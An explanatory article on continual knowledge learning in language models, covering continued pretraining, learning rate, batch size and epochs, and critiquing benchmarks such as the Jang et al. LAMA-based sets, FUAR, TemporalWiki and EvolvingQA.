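# Continual knowledge learning in pretrained language models: benchmarks and the effects of learning rate, batch size and epochs

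## What does it mean to teach new facts to a trained language model?

A language model is a neural network that estimates what comes next in a text. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers that start out random. During pretraining, the long first phase of training, developers run an enormous body of text (the corpus) through the network and repeatedly adjust the weights so that its estimates move closer to the real continuation. The network picks up facts as a by-product, because it cannot reliably continue "The capital of France is" unless something inside it links France to Paris.

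Facts change after a language model's pretraining ends. Continual knowledge learning (CKL) is the problem of training the model further on new text so that it learns new and changed facts while keeping the old ones that are still true. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) named the problem and introduced a benchmark for it. Training a model this way requires choosing a learning rate, a batch size and a number of epochs, which need some explaining before results about them make sense.

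### Where a model keeps its facts

A language model has no list of facts that a programmer could open and correct. Almost all current models are transformers, which turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, or list of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Feed-forward layers, which many papers call MLPs, work on one position at a time, and much of the research on factual memory focuses on them.

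An influential reading comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats such a layer as a lookup device. Leaving out minor terms, the layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the incoming vector, and K and V are two tables of weights. The layer compares x with every row of K (the keys) and computes a score for each. The function f filters the scores, for instance by setting negative ones to zero. The layer then adds up the rows of V (the values), each multiplied by its filtered score, so a key that matches the input adds its value to the output.

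Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes an idealised case with the words "Michael Jordan plays". An attention layer carries the information "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". A feed-forward layer detects the two together and retrieves what the weights associate with the pair, such as playing basketball or belonging to the Chicago Bulls. Another attention layer then carries the result to the last position, where the model needs it to predict "basketball". In the simplest version, the fact is a single weight connecting one feature to another. Real networks, however, represent far more features than they have neurons, so they spread each feature over many neurons. Many facts therefore share the same weights, and an adjustment that helps one can disturb others.

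Researchers still dispute the details of how transformers store facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) argue for a different account, in which the input vector for a person's name already encodes that person's attributes and the feed-forward layer only selects the right one. The dispute matters less for continued training, because on both accounts the fact is stored in parameters that training adjusts.

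A language model can memorise a sentence without learning the fact it states. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as knowing that Paris is the capital of France only if it can use the fact in other wordings, not just reproduce the exact sentence. A test of newly taught facts should therefore ask about them in wordings that did not occur in the training text.

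### Facts that stay, facts that change, facts that are new

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. As the world changes after that date, the model's knowledge becomes outdated, which *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) calls continuous knowledge drift. Some facts change quickly. In the paper's records, the title of world's richest person changed hands six times between January 2024 and September 2025, once for a single day.

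Jang and colleagues sort facts into three kinds by comparing two corpora, the old one behind the original pretraining and the new one for the update:

- A time-invariant fact is in the old corpus, and nothing in the new one could contradict it. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu.
- An updated fact has one answer in the old corpus and a different one in the new. Cristiano Ronaldo's club changed from Juventus to Manchester United in 2021.
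- A new fact is in the new corpus only. For a model whose text ends in April 2019, the winner of the 2020 US presidential election is such a fact.

The developer wants to leave time-invariant facts alone, replace outdated ones and add new ones, all in the same training run. Which category a fact belongs to depends on the model's training cutoff as well as on the world. The 2020 election result is new to a model with a 2019 cutoff and time-invariant for one with a 2022 cutoff. Including a date can also make a fact time-invariant. The club Ronaldo played for in 2010 will never change, although the club he plays for now can.

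"Replaced" is a little too crude for the second kind, because the old answer can still be correct about the past, as Juventus is for a question about 2020. Liu and colleagues criticize existing methods for editing individual facts because they overwrite the old answer without deliberately preserving it as history.

### Why continue instead of starting again

Developers have usually updated an outdated model by pretraining a new one on the old and new text together, according to Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. This quickly becomes expensive if they repeat it for every update. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reported in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), show that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and 3.5 times a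 year since 2020. But a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions to replicate in 2026. The cost argument against full retraining is therefore strongest for developers who want to keep their largest models current.

If a developer retrains a model from scratch on a shuffled mix of old and new text, and the old corpus is hundreds of times larger, the outdated answer to a question may appear far more often than the current one. Jang and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the model will learn the recent answer. Many people who want to update a model could not retrain it this way because they don't have the original corpus. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) note in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* that the developers of almost all open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, do not release it.

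Continued pretraining (CPT), which some papers call "continual pre-training", starts from a model's trained weights and resumes the same training task on a new corpus. The task is usually to predict the next token, but for some models, including the one Jang and colleagues used, it is to fill in hidden words. The new corpus is ordinary text, such as a year of news articles, with the facts scattered through it. Unlike fine-tuning on example tasks, CPT does not require anyone to write questions or label answers.

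Ibrahim and colleagues describe two ways naive continual pretraining can fail. The model may adapt poorly and gain little new knowledge from the training, or it may suffer catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of its earlier abilities. Forgetting occurs because old and new knowledge share the same weights, and training only on new text changes those weights without any signal from the old text to preserve what the model learned from it. Zucchet and colleagues trace part of the damage to the feed-forward layers, where training on facts about unfamiliar people corrupts the associations already stored for familiar ones.

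Continual learning researchers call the two sides of this tension stability and plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) defines stability as the ability to retain performance on earlier tasks, and plasticity as the ability to learn from new data. A model with frozen weights is perfectly stable but has no plasticity. A network that has trained for a very long time may become worse at learning anything new, which is a separate problem from forgetting.

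Acquisition is measured as the gain on questions about new or changed facts after the new training, and forgetting as the loss on facts or skills that the model had before. Öncel and colleagues also count both question by question, treating a change from wrong to right as acquisition and a change from right to wrong as forgetting. This count distinguishes cases in which the overall score changes by the same amount. For example, a model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly before the update and 45 after it may have gained five and lost none, or gained 20 and lost 15.

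CPT differs from retrieval, in which the system looks up documents when a question arrives and gives them to the model. Updating a retrieval system means changing the document store, not the weights. CPT also differs from knowledge editing, which makes a targeted change to the weights for one stated fact, typically in the form subject, relation, object. In CPT the developer supplies only text, and which facts the model learns from it and which it forgets depend largely on how the training is run.

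### The settings of a training run

Before training, the developer cuts the corpus into sequences, pieces of text of some fixed maximum length. Training then repeats one small operation, the gradient step. The model makes its predictions on a handful of sequences, and a formula turns its errors into a single number, the loss. For every weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This quantity is the gradient. Each weight then moves a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

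new weight = old weight − learning rate × average gradient

The learning rate sets how far the weights move. If a weight is 0.500 and its average gradient is 2, a learning rate of 0.001 moves it to 0.498, and a learning rate of 0.01 moves it to 0.480. Practical training software refines this rule with optimisers such as AdamW and Adafactor, which rescale the gradient for each weight. The same learning rate can therefore move the weights by different amounts under different optimisers.

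The learning rate usually changes during training. It rises from near zero to a peak during warmup, which guards against unstable early steps, and then shrinks during decay. Öncel and colleagues, for example, raise the rate linearly over the first 500 steps and then lower it linearly to one-tenth of the peak. Jang and colleagues warm up over the first 10% of the run and decay only to half the peak. The single learning rate reported in a paper is normally the peak, and two runs with the same peak can differ a good deal in how much training happens near it.

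Ibrahim and colleagues observe that most of the strong openly released models finished pretraining with a learning rate that had decayed to a small value. This complicates CPT, because the learning rate must either stay low or be raised again, which they call re-warming.

Batch size is the number of sequences whose gradients are averaged for each weight update. Averaging over more sequences makes the gradient steadier but reduces each sequence's share of the average. If a fact occurs in only one sequence, that sequence contributes one-fortieth of the average in a batch of 40 and one-eightieth in a batch of 80. When a batch does not fit in memory, the software can process it in portions and update the weights only at the end, so the relevant batch size is the total number of sequences per update.

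An epoch is one full pass through the new corpus. After four epochs, the model has trained on every sequence four times.

### How the settings fix the number of steps

Three of these quantities and the number of steps are tied together:

steps = epochs × sequences ÷ batch size

With a corpus of 8,000 sequences and a batch size of 40, one epoch takes 8,000 ÷ 40 = 200 steps, and five epochs take 1,000. If the batch size doubles to 80, five epochs take 500 steps. The model still trains on the same text five times, but with half as many weight updates.

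| Run | Batch size | Epochs | Steps | Passes over each sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 5 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Double the batch, keep the epochs | 80 | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| Double the batch, keep the steps | 80 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Double the epochs, keep the batch | 40 | 10 | 2,000 | 10 |

On a fixed corpus, changing the batch size also changes either the number of steps or the amount of repetition. An experimenter who reports "the effect of batch size" has therefore chosen, knowingly or not, which of the two to change. The learning rate does not appear in the formula because it affects the size of each step but not the number of steps.

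The schedule can shift as well. Suppose all four runs used a fixed warmup of 500 steps. The starting run would reach its peak learning rate halfway through, but the second would reach it only on the last step, so nearly all of its training would take place below the rate the experimenter meant to test. Defining the warmup as a percentage of the run avoids this.

Rearranging the formula can also give a value that a paper leaves out. Jang and colleagues report a batch size of 60, four epochs and about 25,000 steps, which implies roughly 375,000 sequences per epoch (25,000 × 60 ÷ 4).

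Some papers give the batch size in tokens instead of sequences. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues train on 5 billion tokens at a time with a batch of "0.5M tokens" and report 9,537 steps. A batch of exactly 500,000 tokens would take 10,000 steps, so the batch is evidently 524,288 tokens, or 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. Jang and colleagues use a batch of 60 sequences with 350 input tokens each, or 21,000 tokens. The larger batch therefore has about four times as many sequences as the smaller one, but 25 times as many tokens.

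## How does the original benchmark test old, changed and new facts?

The benchmark that Jang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2022 consists of a pretrained model, a year of news to train it on, and about 30,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences to test it before and after training. The model is now long out of date, but later researchers have reused the benchmark's categories and some of its test material, and its results clearly show the trade-off between learning and forgetting.

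### The model and the two corpora

The model is the 737-million-parameter version of T5, a Google model from 2019. Its encoder processes the input and its decoder generates the output. T5 was trained to fill gaps in text, so a sentence with a blank suits it well.

The old corpus consists of C4, about 750 gigabytes of cleaned web pages from April 2019, and a copy of Wikipedia from May 2020. The model trained first on C4, then on Wikipedia with salient span masking, a form of gap-filling that hides names and dates instead of random words.

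Jang and colleagues built the new corpus, CC-RecentNews, from 221,779 news articles published between May 2020 and April 2021. It contains about 168 million tokens, roughly 1/750 the size of C4.

Of the two old parts, C4 ends in April 2019 and the Wikipedia copy ends in May 2020. Events from the 13 months between could be in the Wikipedia copy but not in C4, which causes problems later.

### Four sets of blanks

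The test format comes from LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a probe introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). LAMA turns a stored fact, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence), into a sentence with the last part missing, like "Dante was born in ___". Jang and colleagues count a fact as known if the model fills the blank correctly without any training on the test format. Their main score is exact match, the percentage of blanks where the model's output is the listed answer and nothing else.

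| Probe set | Facts tested | Sentences | Average answer length (tokens) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvariantLAMA | Time-invariant | 17,474 | 1.3 | iPod Touch is produced by ___ (Apple) |
| UpdatedLAMA | Changed | 924 | 9.4 | ___ is the prime minister of England (Theresa May, then Boris Johnson) |
| NewLAMA | New | 797 | 8.7 | Tesla invested ___ in the digital currency bitcoin (1.5 billion) |
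| NewLAMA-Easy | New, with a looser check | 11,177 | 6.1 | ... after missing the last ___ games (six) |

InvariantLAMA is a subset of LAMA. LAMA's largest part draws on Wikipedia and the Wikidata database, and covers 41 relations such as "was born in" and "works for". Jang and colleagues kept 28 that they judged would not change over time and dropped the rest, including "works for". They also removed sentences whose answer appears in the subject, because a model can fill those in without knowing the fact. More than half of the remaining answers are place names.

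The other three sets are new, and people had to write them from the news articles.

### How annotators told a changed fact from a new one

A question generator produced a list of questions from one article in CC-RecentNews. A crowd worker picked the question about the most recent information and rewrote it as a sentence with a blank. The original T5 then filled in the blank, and the next person used its answer as a first guess to look up.

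That person was one of 11 hired annotators, who searched C4 through a public search page. The outcome depended on what C4 contained:

- If C4 gave a different answer from the news article, the fact had changed, and the sentence went into UpdatedLAMA.
- If C4 gave the same answer as the article, the annotator discarded the sentence, since the fact was neither changed nor new.
- If the annotator found no answer in C4, the sentence went into NewLAMA.

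Because this work is slow, both sets have fewer than a thousand sentences. For NewLAMA-Easy, Jang and colleagues skipped the C4 search. A crowd worker judged whether an article contained information that people were unlikely to have known before May 2020, and chose one sentence and one name or number in it to hide. One program rewrote the sentence to make sense on its own, and another reworded it by translating it into German and back. Two other workers then had to agree on the answer. The translation introduced some errors. For example, the full version of the sentence in the table says an American football player had a "nuclear injury", which was evidently a core injury in the original.

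The C4 search is the most careful part of the construction, but it still let in some odd items. One UpdatedLAMA sentence is about the governor of New York, with Martin Van Buren as the old answer and Andrew Cuomo as the new one. Van Buren held the office in 1829 and Cuomo from 2011 to 2021, so the answer didn't change between the two corpora; an annotator had found an old text. Another sentence gives Luis Enrique as the former manager of the football club Chelsea, which he never managed. Finding no answer in C4 can also make an old fact look new. Jang and colleagues print five NewLAMA sentences to show how the model's answers shift during training. One is about who founded bitcoin and another about who hosts the Ellen DeGeneres show, and both facts predate 2020.

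Some of the updates also date from the 13-month gap. Boris Johnson became prime minister in July 2019 and Christine Lagarde became head of the European Central Bank that November. Both count as updates because C4 predates them, but the Wikipedia copy in the old corpus was made after them. It is hard to tell from a handful of printed examples how common such items are, and they are a reason not to read much into a difference of one or two points on either small set.

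### One number for the trade-off

Jang and colleagues combine the scores in a ratio called FUAR, for Forgotten / (Updated + Acquired) Ratio. The general formula handles any number of successive corpora. With one old and one new corpus it reduces to

FUAR = max(0, I₀ − I₁) ÷ [max(0, U₁ − U₀) + max(0, N₁ − N₀)]

I, U and N are the scores on InvariantLAMA, UpdatedLAMA and NewLAMA, with subscript 0 for scores before the new training and 1 for scores after it. The numerator is the loss on old facts and the denominator is the gain on changed and new ones. Lower is better. A value of 1 means the model lost one point on old facts for each point it gained, and 0 means it lost nothing.

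Plain continued pretraining, with no special measures against forgetting, took Jang and colleagues' T5 from 24.17 to 12.89 on InvariantLAMA, from 1.62 to 10.17 on UpdatedLAMA and from 1.88 to 3.77 on NewLAMA. So:

- loss on old facts: 24.17 − 12.89 = 11.28
- gain on changed facts: 10.17 − 1.62 = 8.55
- gain on new facts: 3.77 − 1.88 = 1.89
- FUAR = 11.28 ÷ (8.55 + 1.89) = 11.28 ÷ 10.44 = 1.08

The max(0, ·) terms replace any negative difference with zero. On the top line, this gives a ratio of 0 to a model whose old-fact score improves, however large the improvement. On the bottom line, it prevents a model that got worse on new facts from getting a negative ratio, which would rank as excellent because lower is better. In one failed experiment with GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, the learning rate was too high. The old-fact score fell from 38.11 to 23.03, and the new-fact score fell from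 4.37 to 1.64. Without the max, the ratio would be 15.08 ÷ −2.73, or about −5.5. With it, the bottom line is zero and the ratio is undefined. Jang and colleagues write "no gain" in such cases and treat them as the worst possible outcome.

The original paper describes FUAR as the number of old facts lost for each fact gained, which isn't quite right, because the formula uses percentages and the sets differ greatly in size. Plain training lost 11.28% of the 17,474 sentences testing old facts, about 1,970. It gained 8.55% of the 924 testing changed facts and 1.89% of the 797 testing new ones, about 94 in all. That is 21 sentences lost for each one gained, while FUAR is 1.08. The ratio of 21 is no better a measure of the trade-off, since it depends on how many sentences the researchers happened to write for each set. FUAR can rank methods tested on the same sentences, but it doesn't measure how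 much old knowledge a model loses for the new knowledge it gains.

### The methods

The main experiment trains T5 on CC-RecentNews for four epochs, about 25,000 steps, using either plain training or one of three other types of method.

RecAdam penalises the model for moving its weights away from where they started. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Recall and Learn* for fine-tuning on example tasks. It minimises

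λ(t) × (loss on the new text) + (1 − λ(t)) × ½γ Σ(θ − θ*)²

where θ* is the original value of each weight θ, and γ, set to 5,000, controls how hard the penalty pulls. The factor λ(t) climbs from near 0 to 1 as training goes on, so the penalty fades. Under the slowest fade that Jang and colleagues tried, it is practically gone by step 1,500 of 25,000. For the remaining nine-tenths of the run RecAdam is ordinary training.

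He, Liu and Cho (2019) proposed Mix-Review, a form of replay, in *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*. It mixes a random sample of old text into the new text in each epoch, and the sample shrinks from epoch to epoch. With their preferred settings, the first epoch has four times as much old text as new, and each later epoch has 70% as much old text as the one before. Jang and colleagues used English Wikipedia as the old text.

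The other three methods freeze some of the original weights and add new ones to hold the new knowledge:

- LoRA adds pairs of small matrices to the attention layers and trains those.
- K-Adapter adds k whole new layers, with k set to 2 or 3. Here each is an ordinary transformer layer.
- Modular, which Jang and colleagues designed themselves, adds a second, much smaller encoder next to the original one, starting from random weights, and adds the two encoders' outputs together.

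The names LoRA and K-Adapter are misleading here. In their original form, both methods freeze the entire pretrained model. Jang and colleagues froze only the encoder, because they found that T5 did better overall if the decoder could still change. Their "LoRA" model therefore has about 403 million trainable parameters out of 738 million. LoRA usually trains only a percent or so of the weights, so this row is not evidence about LoRA in its usual form.

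### What happened to T5

| Method | Trainable / total parameters (millions) | InvariantLAMA | UpdatedLAMA | NewLAMA | NewLAMA-Easy | FUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 / 737 | 24.17 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 10.32 | n/a |
| Plain training | 737 / 737 | 12.89 | 10.17 | 3.77 | 17.75 | 1.08 |
| RecAdam | 737 / 737 | 13.20 | 12.55 | 4.02 | 17.85 | 0.84 |
| Mix-Review | 737 / 737 | 13.92 | 6.49 | 2.89 | 14.86 | 1.74 |
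| LoRA (encoder frozen) | 403 / 738 | 16.58 | 12.77 | 4.52 | 19.56 | 0.55 |
| K-Adapter, k = 2 | 427 / 762 | 19.59 | 12.34 | 5.03 | 18.75 | 0.33 |
| K-Adapter, k = 3 | 440 / 775 | 19.76 | 12.66 | 4.02 | 19.00 | 0.33 |
| Modular | 438 / 773 | 20.29 | 12.66 | 4.65 | 19.24 | 0.28 |

With plain training, the model lost nearly half of its score on old facts. Modular did best. It lost 24.17 − 20.29 = 3.88 points on old facts and gained 11.04 on changed facts and 2.77 on new ones, so its FUAR is 3.88 ÷ 13.81 = 0.28. It forgot about a third as much as plain training and learned more, which suggests that a model can learn more without forgetting more.

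Every method that adds parameters also freezes the encoder, and no row freezes the encoder without adding parameters, so the table supports a slightly narrower claim than Jang and colleagues' conclusion that adding parameters is what works. LoRA comes close to the missing comparison because it adds only about a million parameters, and its old-fact score is 3.7 points higher than plain training's. Freezing half the model may account for much of that gain. K-Adapter and Modular raise the score further, to about 20, which is better evidence for the added layers.

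RecAdam barely helped with old facts, scoring 13.20 against 12.89, which is unsurprising if its penalty disappears so early. Mix-Review's poor result is more puzzling, because replay is a strong method in other kinds of continual learning and InvariantLAMA comes from Wikipedia, the text that Mix-Review replays. It saved only one point on old facts and learned the least, giving it the worst ratio in the table, 1.74. When Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Large on a tenth of the news, Mix-Review's old-fact score rose slightly, from 38.11 to 38.93. The architecture, learning rate and test procedure all differed, so the T5 result is weak grounds for dismissing replay.

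All the T5 runs in the table used a peak learning rate of 0.001. In a smaller experiment, Jang and colleagues found that plain training at lower rates led to less forgetting but also less learning, so the ratio of 1.08 describes plain training only at this setting.

### Two updates in a row

Developers have to update a model repeatedly to keep it current. To imitate this, Jang and colleagues took a random tenth of CC-RecentNews and split it by date at November 2020. One set of models trained on the whole tenth at once for 5,000 steps. Another trained on the earlier half and then the later half, for 2,500 steps each. Both sets trained on each article eight times.

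In the table below, the first two score columns are for old facts, where the score before any update was 24.17. The last two are for NewLAMA-Easy sentences about the earlier half of the news, where the starting score was 8.69.

| Method | Old facts after one combined update | Old facts after two updates | Earlier news after the first of two updates | Earlier news after the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
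| Plain training | 11.86 | 9.40 | 20.60 | 14.37 |
| RecAdam | 11.85 | 7.25 | 20.42 | 14.56 |
| Mix-Review | 14.36 | 13.20 | 15.88 | 17.20 |
| LoRA (encoder frozen) | 14.26 | 13.25 | 20.79 | 16.07 |
| K-Adapter, k = 2 | 18.16 | 15.78 | 20.60 | 16.07 |
| K-Adapter, k = 3 | 17.12 | 15.47 | 18.15 | 15.31 |
| Modular | 16.40 | 14.66 | 18.90 | 15.31 |

With every method, the model kept fewer old facts after two updates than after one, given the same text and number of steps. Jang and colleagues suggest that the learning rate schedule may be part of the cause, because it restarts with each update and so raises the rate to its peak a second time.

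That can't fully explain the forgetting under plain training. The old-fact score there had already fallen to 9.68 after the first of the two updates, below the 11.86 of the model that trained on all the text at once for twice as many steps. The second update lowered it by only another 0.28. Most of the damage to plain training came from running eight epochs on a very small corpus, and Jang and colleagues name repeated data as a critical cause of forgetting. The second update hurt the other methods much more. K-Adapter with two layers, for instance, scored 19.11 after the first update and 15.78 after the second.

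The second update also erased some recent learning. Plain training had raised the model's score on the earlier news by about 12 points, but the model lost half of that gain while learning the later news. Only Mix-Review did better.

In the two-update experiment, Jang and colleagues count only the original old facts in FUAR's numerator, so forgetting news from the first update doesn't worsen a method's score. Plain training has a better ratio after two updates (1.06) than after one (1.53), although the model remembers fewer old facts. The two ratios aren't comparable, because one divides by gains on the later news only and the other by gains on all the news.

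Another problem is that the methods that add parameters need new ones for each update. Modular adds 36 million each time, about 5% of the original model's parameter count.

### How much the scores can bear

The scores are low throughout. T5 answered fewer than a quarter of the "old facts" correctly before the new training. The best NewLAMA score, 5.03, is about 40 correct sentences out of 797, compared with about 30 for plain training. Chance alone moves a score by around 0.7 points on a set of that size and difficulty, so the NewLAMA results are enough to show that the models learned little but not to rank the methods. InvariantLAMA has 17,474 sentences, which is enough to rank them.

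InvariantLAMA inherits its faults from LAMA, and *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) describes them before introducing a replacement for LAMA. LAMA accepts only one answer per blank, even when several are right. For a country that borders Germany, it accepts Poland and marks Denmark wrong. InvariantLAMA kept this relation and the one for twin cities. The answers are also unevenly distributed. In LAMA's relation between places and continents, which InvariantLAMA kept too, 72% of the answers are "Antarctica" because Wikidata lists so many small islands there. A model can score well on these sentences by habitually answering "Antarctica", so its score can fall when it loses that habit, even if it hasn't forgotten any geography.

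InvariantLAMA has one template for each relation, and the wording of a prompt can also affect accuracy. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this kind of probing, describes work in which BERT, another gap-filling model, became much less accurate when researchers added irrelevant statements or a negation to the prompt.

Exact-match scoring makes all of this worse because it can count a defensible answer as forgetting. Jang and colleagues print sample predictions for the sentence "The capital of Roman Empire is ___", where the expected answer is Rome. The plainly trained model answered Rome for two epochs and then "Constantino", which is Constantinople cut off by the four-token limit on answers. The benchmark counts this as forgetting, though Constantinople did become the empire's capital in the fourth century. Other samples show real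 losses. For example, the same model began to give Khmer, and then Malaya, as the native language of a French actress.

Some of the lost knowledge may also be recoverable. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned each updated model on KILT, a collection of 11 datasets for tasks that need facts from Wikipedia, such as answering questions and checking claims. On the one dataset that tests relations absent from the fine-tuning examples, plain training had cut the score from 4.40 to 2.04, much like the drop on InvariantLAMA. On most of the others the loss was small, and on one open-domain question dataset the score fell only from 25.63 to 24.93. Jang and colleagues consider two explanations. Fine-tuning may have brought back facts that were still in the weights but hard to reach, or it may have taught them again, since such datasets often share answers between training and test questions. Either way, a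 model that loses half its score on fill-in-the-blank questions may lose much less on other tasks after fine-tuning.

The ratio depends heavily on which sentences are in the denominator. Replacing NewLAMA with NewLAMA-Easy improves plain training's ratio from 1.08 to 0.71 without any change to the model. Jang and colleagues' table of F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words, appears to contain this swap. It lists a ratio of 0.68 for plain training, but the F1 scores beside it give that number only with NewLAMA-Easy in the denominator. With NewLAMA, which the label specifies, the ratio is 0.99.

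FUAR is a ratio, so it can't show how much a model learned. A method that loses one point and gains two has the same FUAR as a method that loses ten and gains twenty. In the GPT-2 experiment, Mix-Review got a perfect 0 because its old-fact score did not fall, but it also had the smallest gain on new facts of any method, a little over one point. *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, is therefore too generous when it describes a value below 1 as a sign of "high learning efficacy". A model that barely changes will usually score well on FUAR, so the ratio is only useful alongside the scores used to calculate it.

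### What came after T5

The benchmark is poorly suited to GPT-2 and almost all current language models. They only predict the next token, so they cannot fill a blank at the start of a sentence, where most of the blanks for changed and new facts are. Jang and colleagues therefore switched to a question-and-answer version for GPT-2 and trained the model briefly on that format before testing.

Jang and colleagues announced the release of their data and code, but Seo, Lee and Yeo (2024), in *Train-Attention*, left the benchmark out of their tests because it was "not publicly available". They built a substitute around the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, taking old facts from the same 28 time-invariant relations. They tested the model beforehand and kept 500 facts it got right and 500 it got wrong, so the old-fact score starts at 100% and the new-fact score at zero. This avoids the problem of starting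 with a model that knew only a quarter of the old facts.

Invented facts don't require a search of C4 to check whether the old corpus contained them. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports training models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on twenty invented facts one after another, and asking five types of held-out question about each. The drawbacks are the small scale and a setting quite unlike a year of news.

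Öncel and colleagues also used real news, but they counted gains and losses question by question and reported them separately instead of dividing losses by gains. They updated six open models from the OLMo2, Llama and Gemma families, with one to eight billion parameters, and tested them on questions drawn from daily news, split at each model's knowledge cutoff. On true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 gained 25.3% of the questions and lost 13.1%. FUAR would have counted only the net gain of 12.2 points.

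## How do later benchmarks test models on facts that change with time?

The 2021 benchmark covers a single year of news, and people had to check its changed facts by hand. Later researchers used programs and language models for this work, which let them build longer series of updates.

### Wikipedia, month by month

*TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022), a sequel from the group behind the original benchmark, uses monthly copies of English Wikipedia. A program compares two consecutive copies and keeps only the new articles and the new or altered sentences. This leaves about 347 million tokens a month, out of 4.6 billion in the whole encyclopedia.

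A second program does the same with the subject-relation-object facts in Wikidata. It labels a fact "unchanged" if it appears in both copies and "changed" if it has a new relation or object. The "changed" category therefore mixes updated facts with new ones, which the 2021 benchmark kept apart. The program keeps a changed fact only if its subject has an article in that month's changed text and the object appears there. It also caps any single answer at 5% of the set to avoid LAMA's "Antarctica" problem. For August to September 2021, these filters cut 1.2 million candidate changes to 1,776.

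The score is perplexity, which measures how surprised the model is by a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A perplexity of 300 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 300 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The scores below are high because each test item is a subject, relation and object run together, which doesn't read like a normal sentence.

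The model, GPT-2 Large, was first trained on the whole August 2021 Wikipedia and then went through four monthly updates. The table gives its perplexity after the first and last updates.

| Method | Unchanged facts, first update | Changed facts, first update | Unchanged facts, fourth update | Changed facts, fourth update | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 386 | 365 | 357 | 452 | 0 |
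| Training on the whole new Wikipedia | 379 | 360 | 381 | 435 | 24 |
| Training on the changed text only | 409 | 284 | 392 | 365 | 2.5 |
| Changed text with Mix-Review (replay) | 338 | 275 | 314 | 323 | 6 |
| Changed text with LoRA | 387 | 333 | 362 | 408 | 2 |
| Changed text with K-Adapter | 340 | 297 | 334 | 375 | 2 |

Training on the whole encyclopedia hardly helped with changed facts, although the encyclopedia contains every changed sentence. Training on only the changed text worked much better for those facts and took about a tenth of the time, but the model got worse on unchanged facts. The 12-fold saving highlighted in the paper is for K-Adapter, which improved on both kinds of fact. Replay, the worst method in the T5 experiment, had the best average score in the last update. LoRA, used here in its original form, forgot almost nothing but learned less than plain training.

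In Jang and colleagues' experiments, plain training raised a model's perplexity on unchanged facts by 6% after one update, 15% after two and 33% after three, but by only 10% after four, compared with the model before any update. They conclude that forgetting grows as updates accumulate, though the trend is less steady than they suggest.

A Wikipedia edit also may not reflect a change in the world. An editor may add a fact that has been true for decades, and the program will classify it as "changed". The paper acknowledges this, and also that the benchmark ignores deletions, so it can't test whether a model drops a claim that editors removed as false.

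*Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) presents EvolvingQA, a benchmark covering six monthly Wikipedia updates from March to August 2023. GPT-3.5 compares the old and new versions of an edited passage and classifies the edit as a changed fact or mere rewording. If a fact changed, it writes a question with two answers, the outdated one and the updated one. UpdatedLAMA, the set of changed facts in the 2021 benchmark, counts only the new answer as correct, so it can't show whether a model that misses the new answer still gives the old one.

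The model is again the 737-million-parameter T5. After six updates with plain training, its exact-match score on unchanged facts fell from 5.17% to 3.11%, while K-Adapter and LoRA, with only the encoder frozen, kept it at about 4.4%. On the edited facts for August, the plainly trained model gave the outdated answer to 2.10% of questions and the updated answer to 2.05%. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a failure to replace old knowledge, and attribute it to gradients too small to overwrite the old answer.

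The model had very little old knowledge to replace, though. Before any update, it gave the outdated answer to 2.65% of the August questions and the updated answer, which it had never been taught, to 2.33%. When Kim and colleagues turned the test into a choice between the two answers, the updated models still picked the outdated one more than half the time, but random guessing would pick it half the time. The questions are answerable, since a system that retrieved passages gave the updated answer 21% of the time in August and the outdated one 4%.

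### A stream that the model sees once

The 2021 experiments trained models on the same news several times. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Online Continual Knowledge Learning for Language Models*, study what happens when facts arrive too fast for that. They turn Wikidata facts from 2019 to 2023 into short dated sentences and train a smaller T5, with 222 million parameters, on each sentence once, in order.

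Under this restriction, the 2021 ranking of methods nearly reverses. On a stream that repeats some facts, Mix-Review raised the exact-match score from 0.50% to 23.26%, and plain training raised it to 21.41%. LoRA reached 16.42%, K-Adapter 15.21%, and Modular, the best method in 2021, 13.61%. On a stream without repeats, Mix-Review and plain training scored similarly, at 15.38% and 15.09%. Wu and colleagues suggest that LoRA did badly because it has fewer weights to train.

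They also propose two new measures. Knowledge Acquisition Rate multiplies the net gain in knowledge by the number of tokens processed per second, so a slow method scores badly even if it learns well:

rate = (forward transfer + backward transfer) × total tokens ÷ training time

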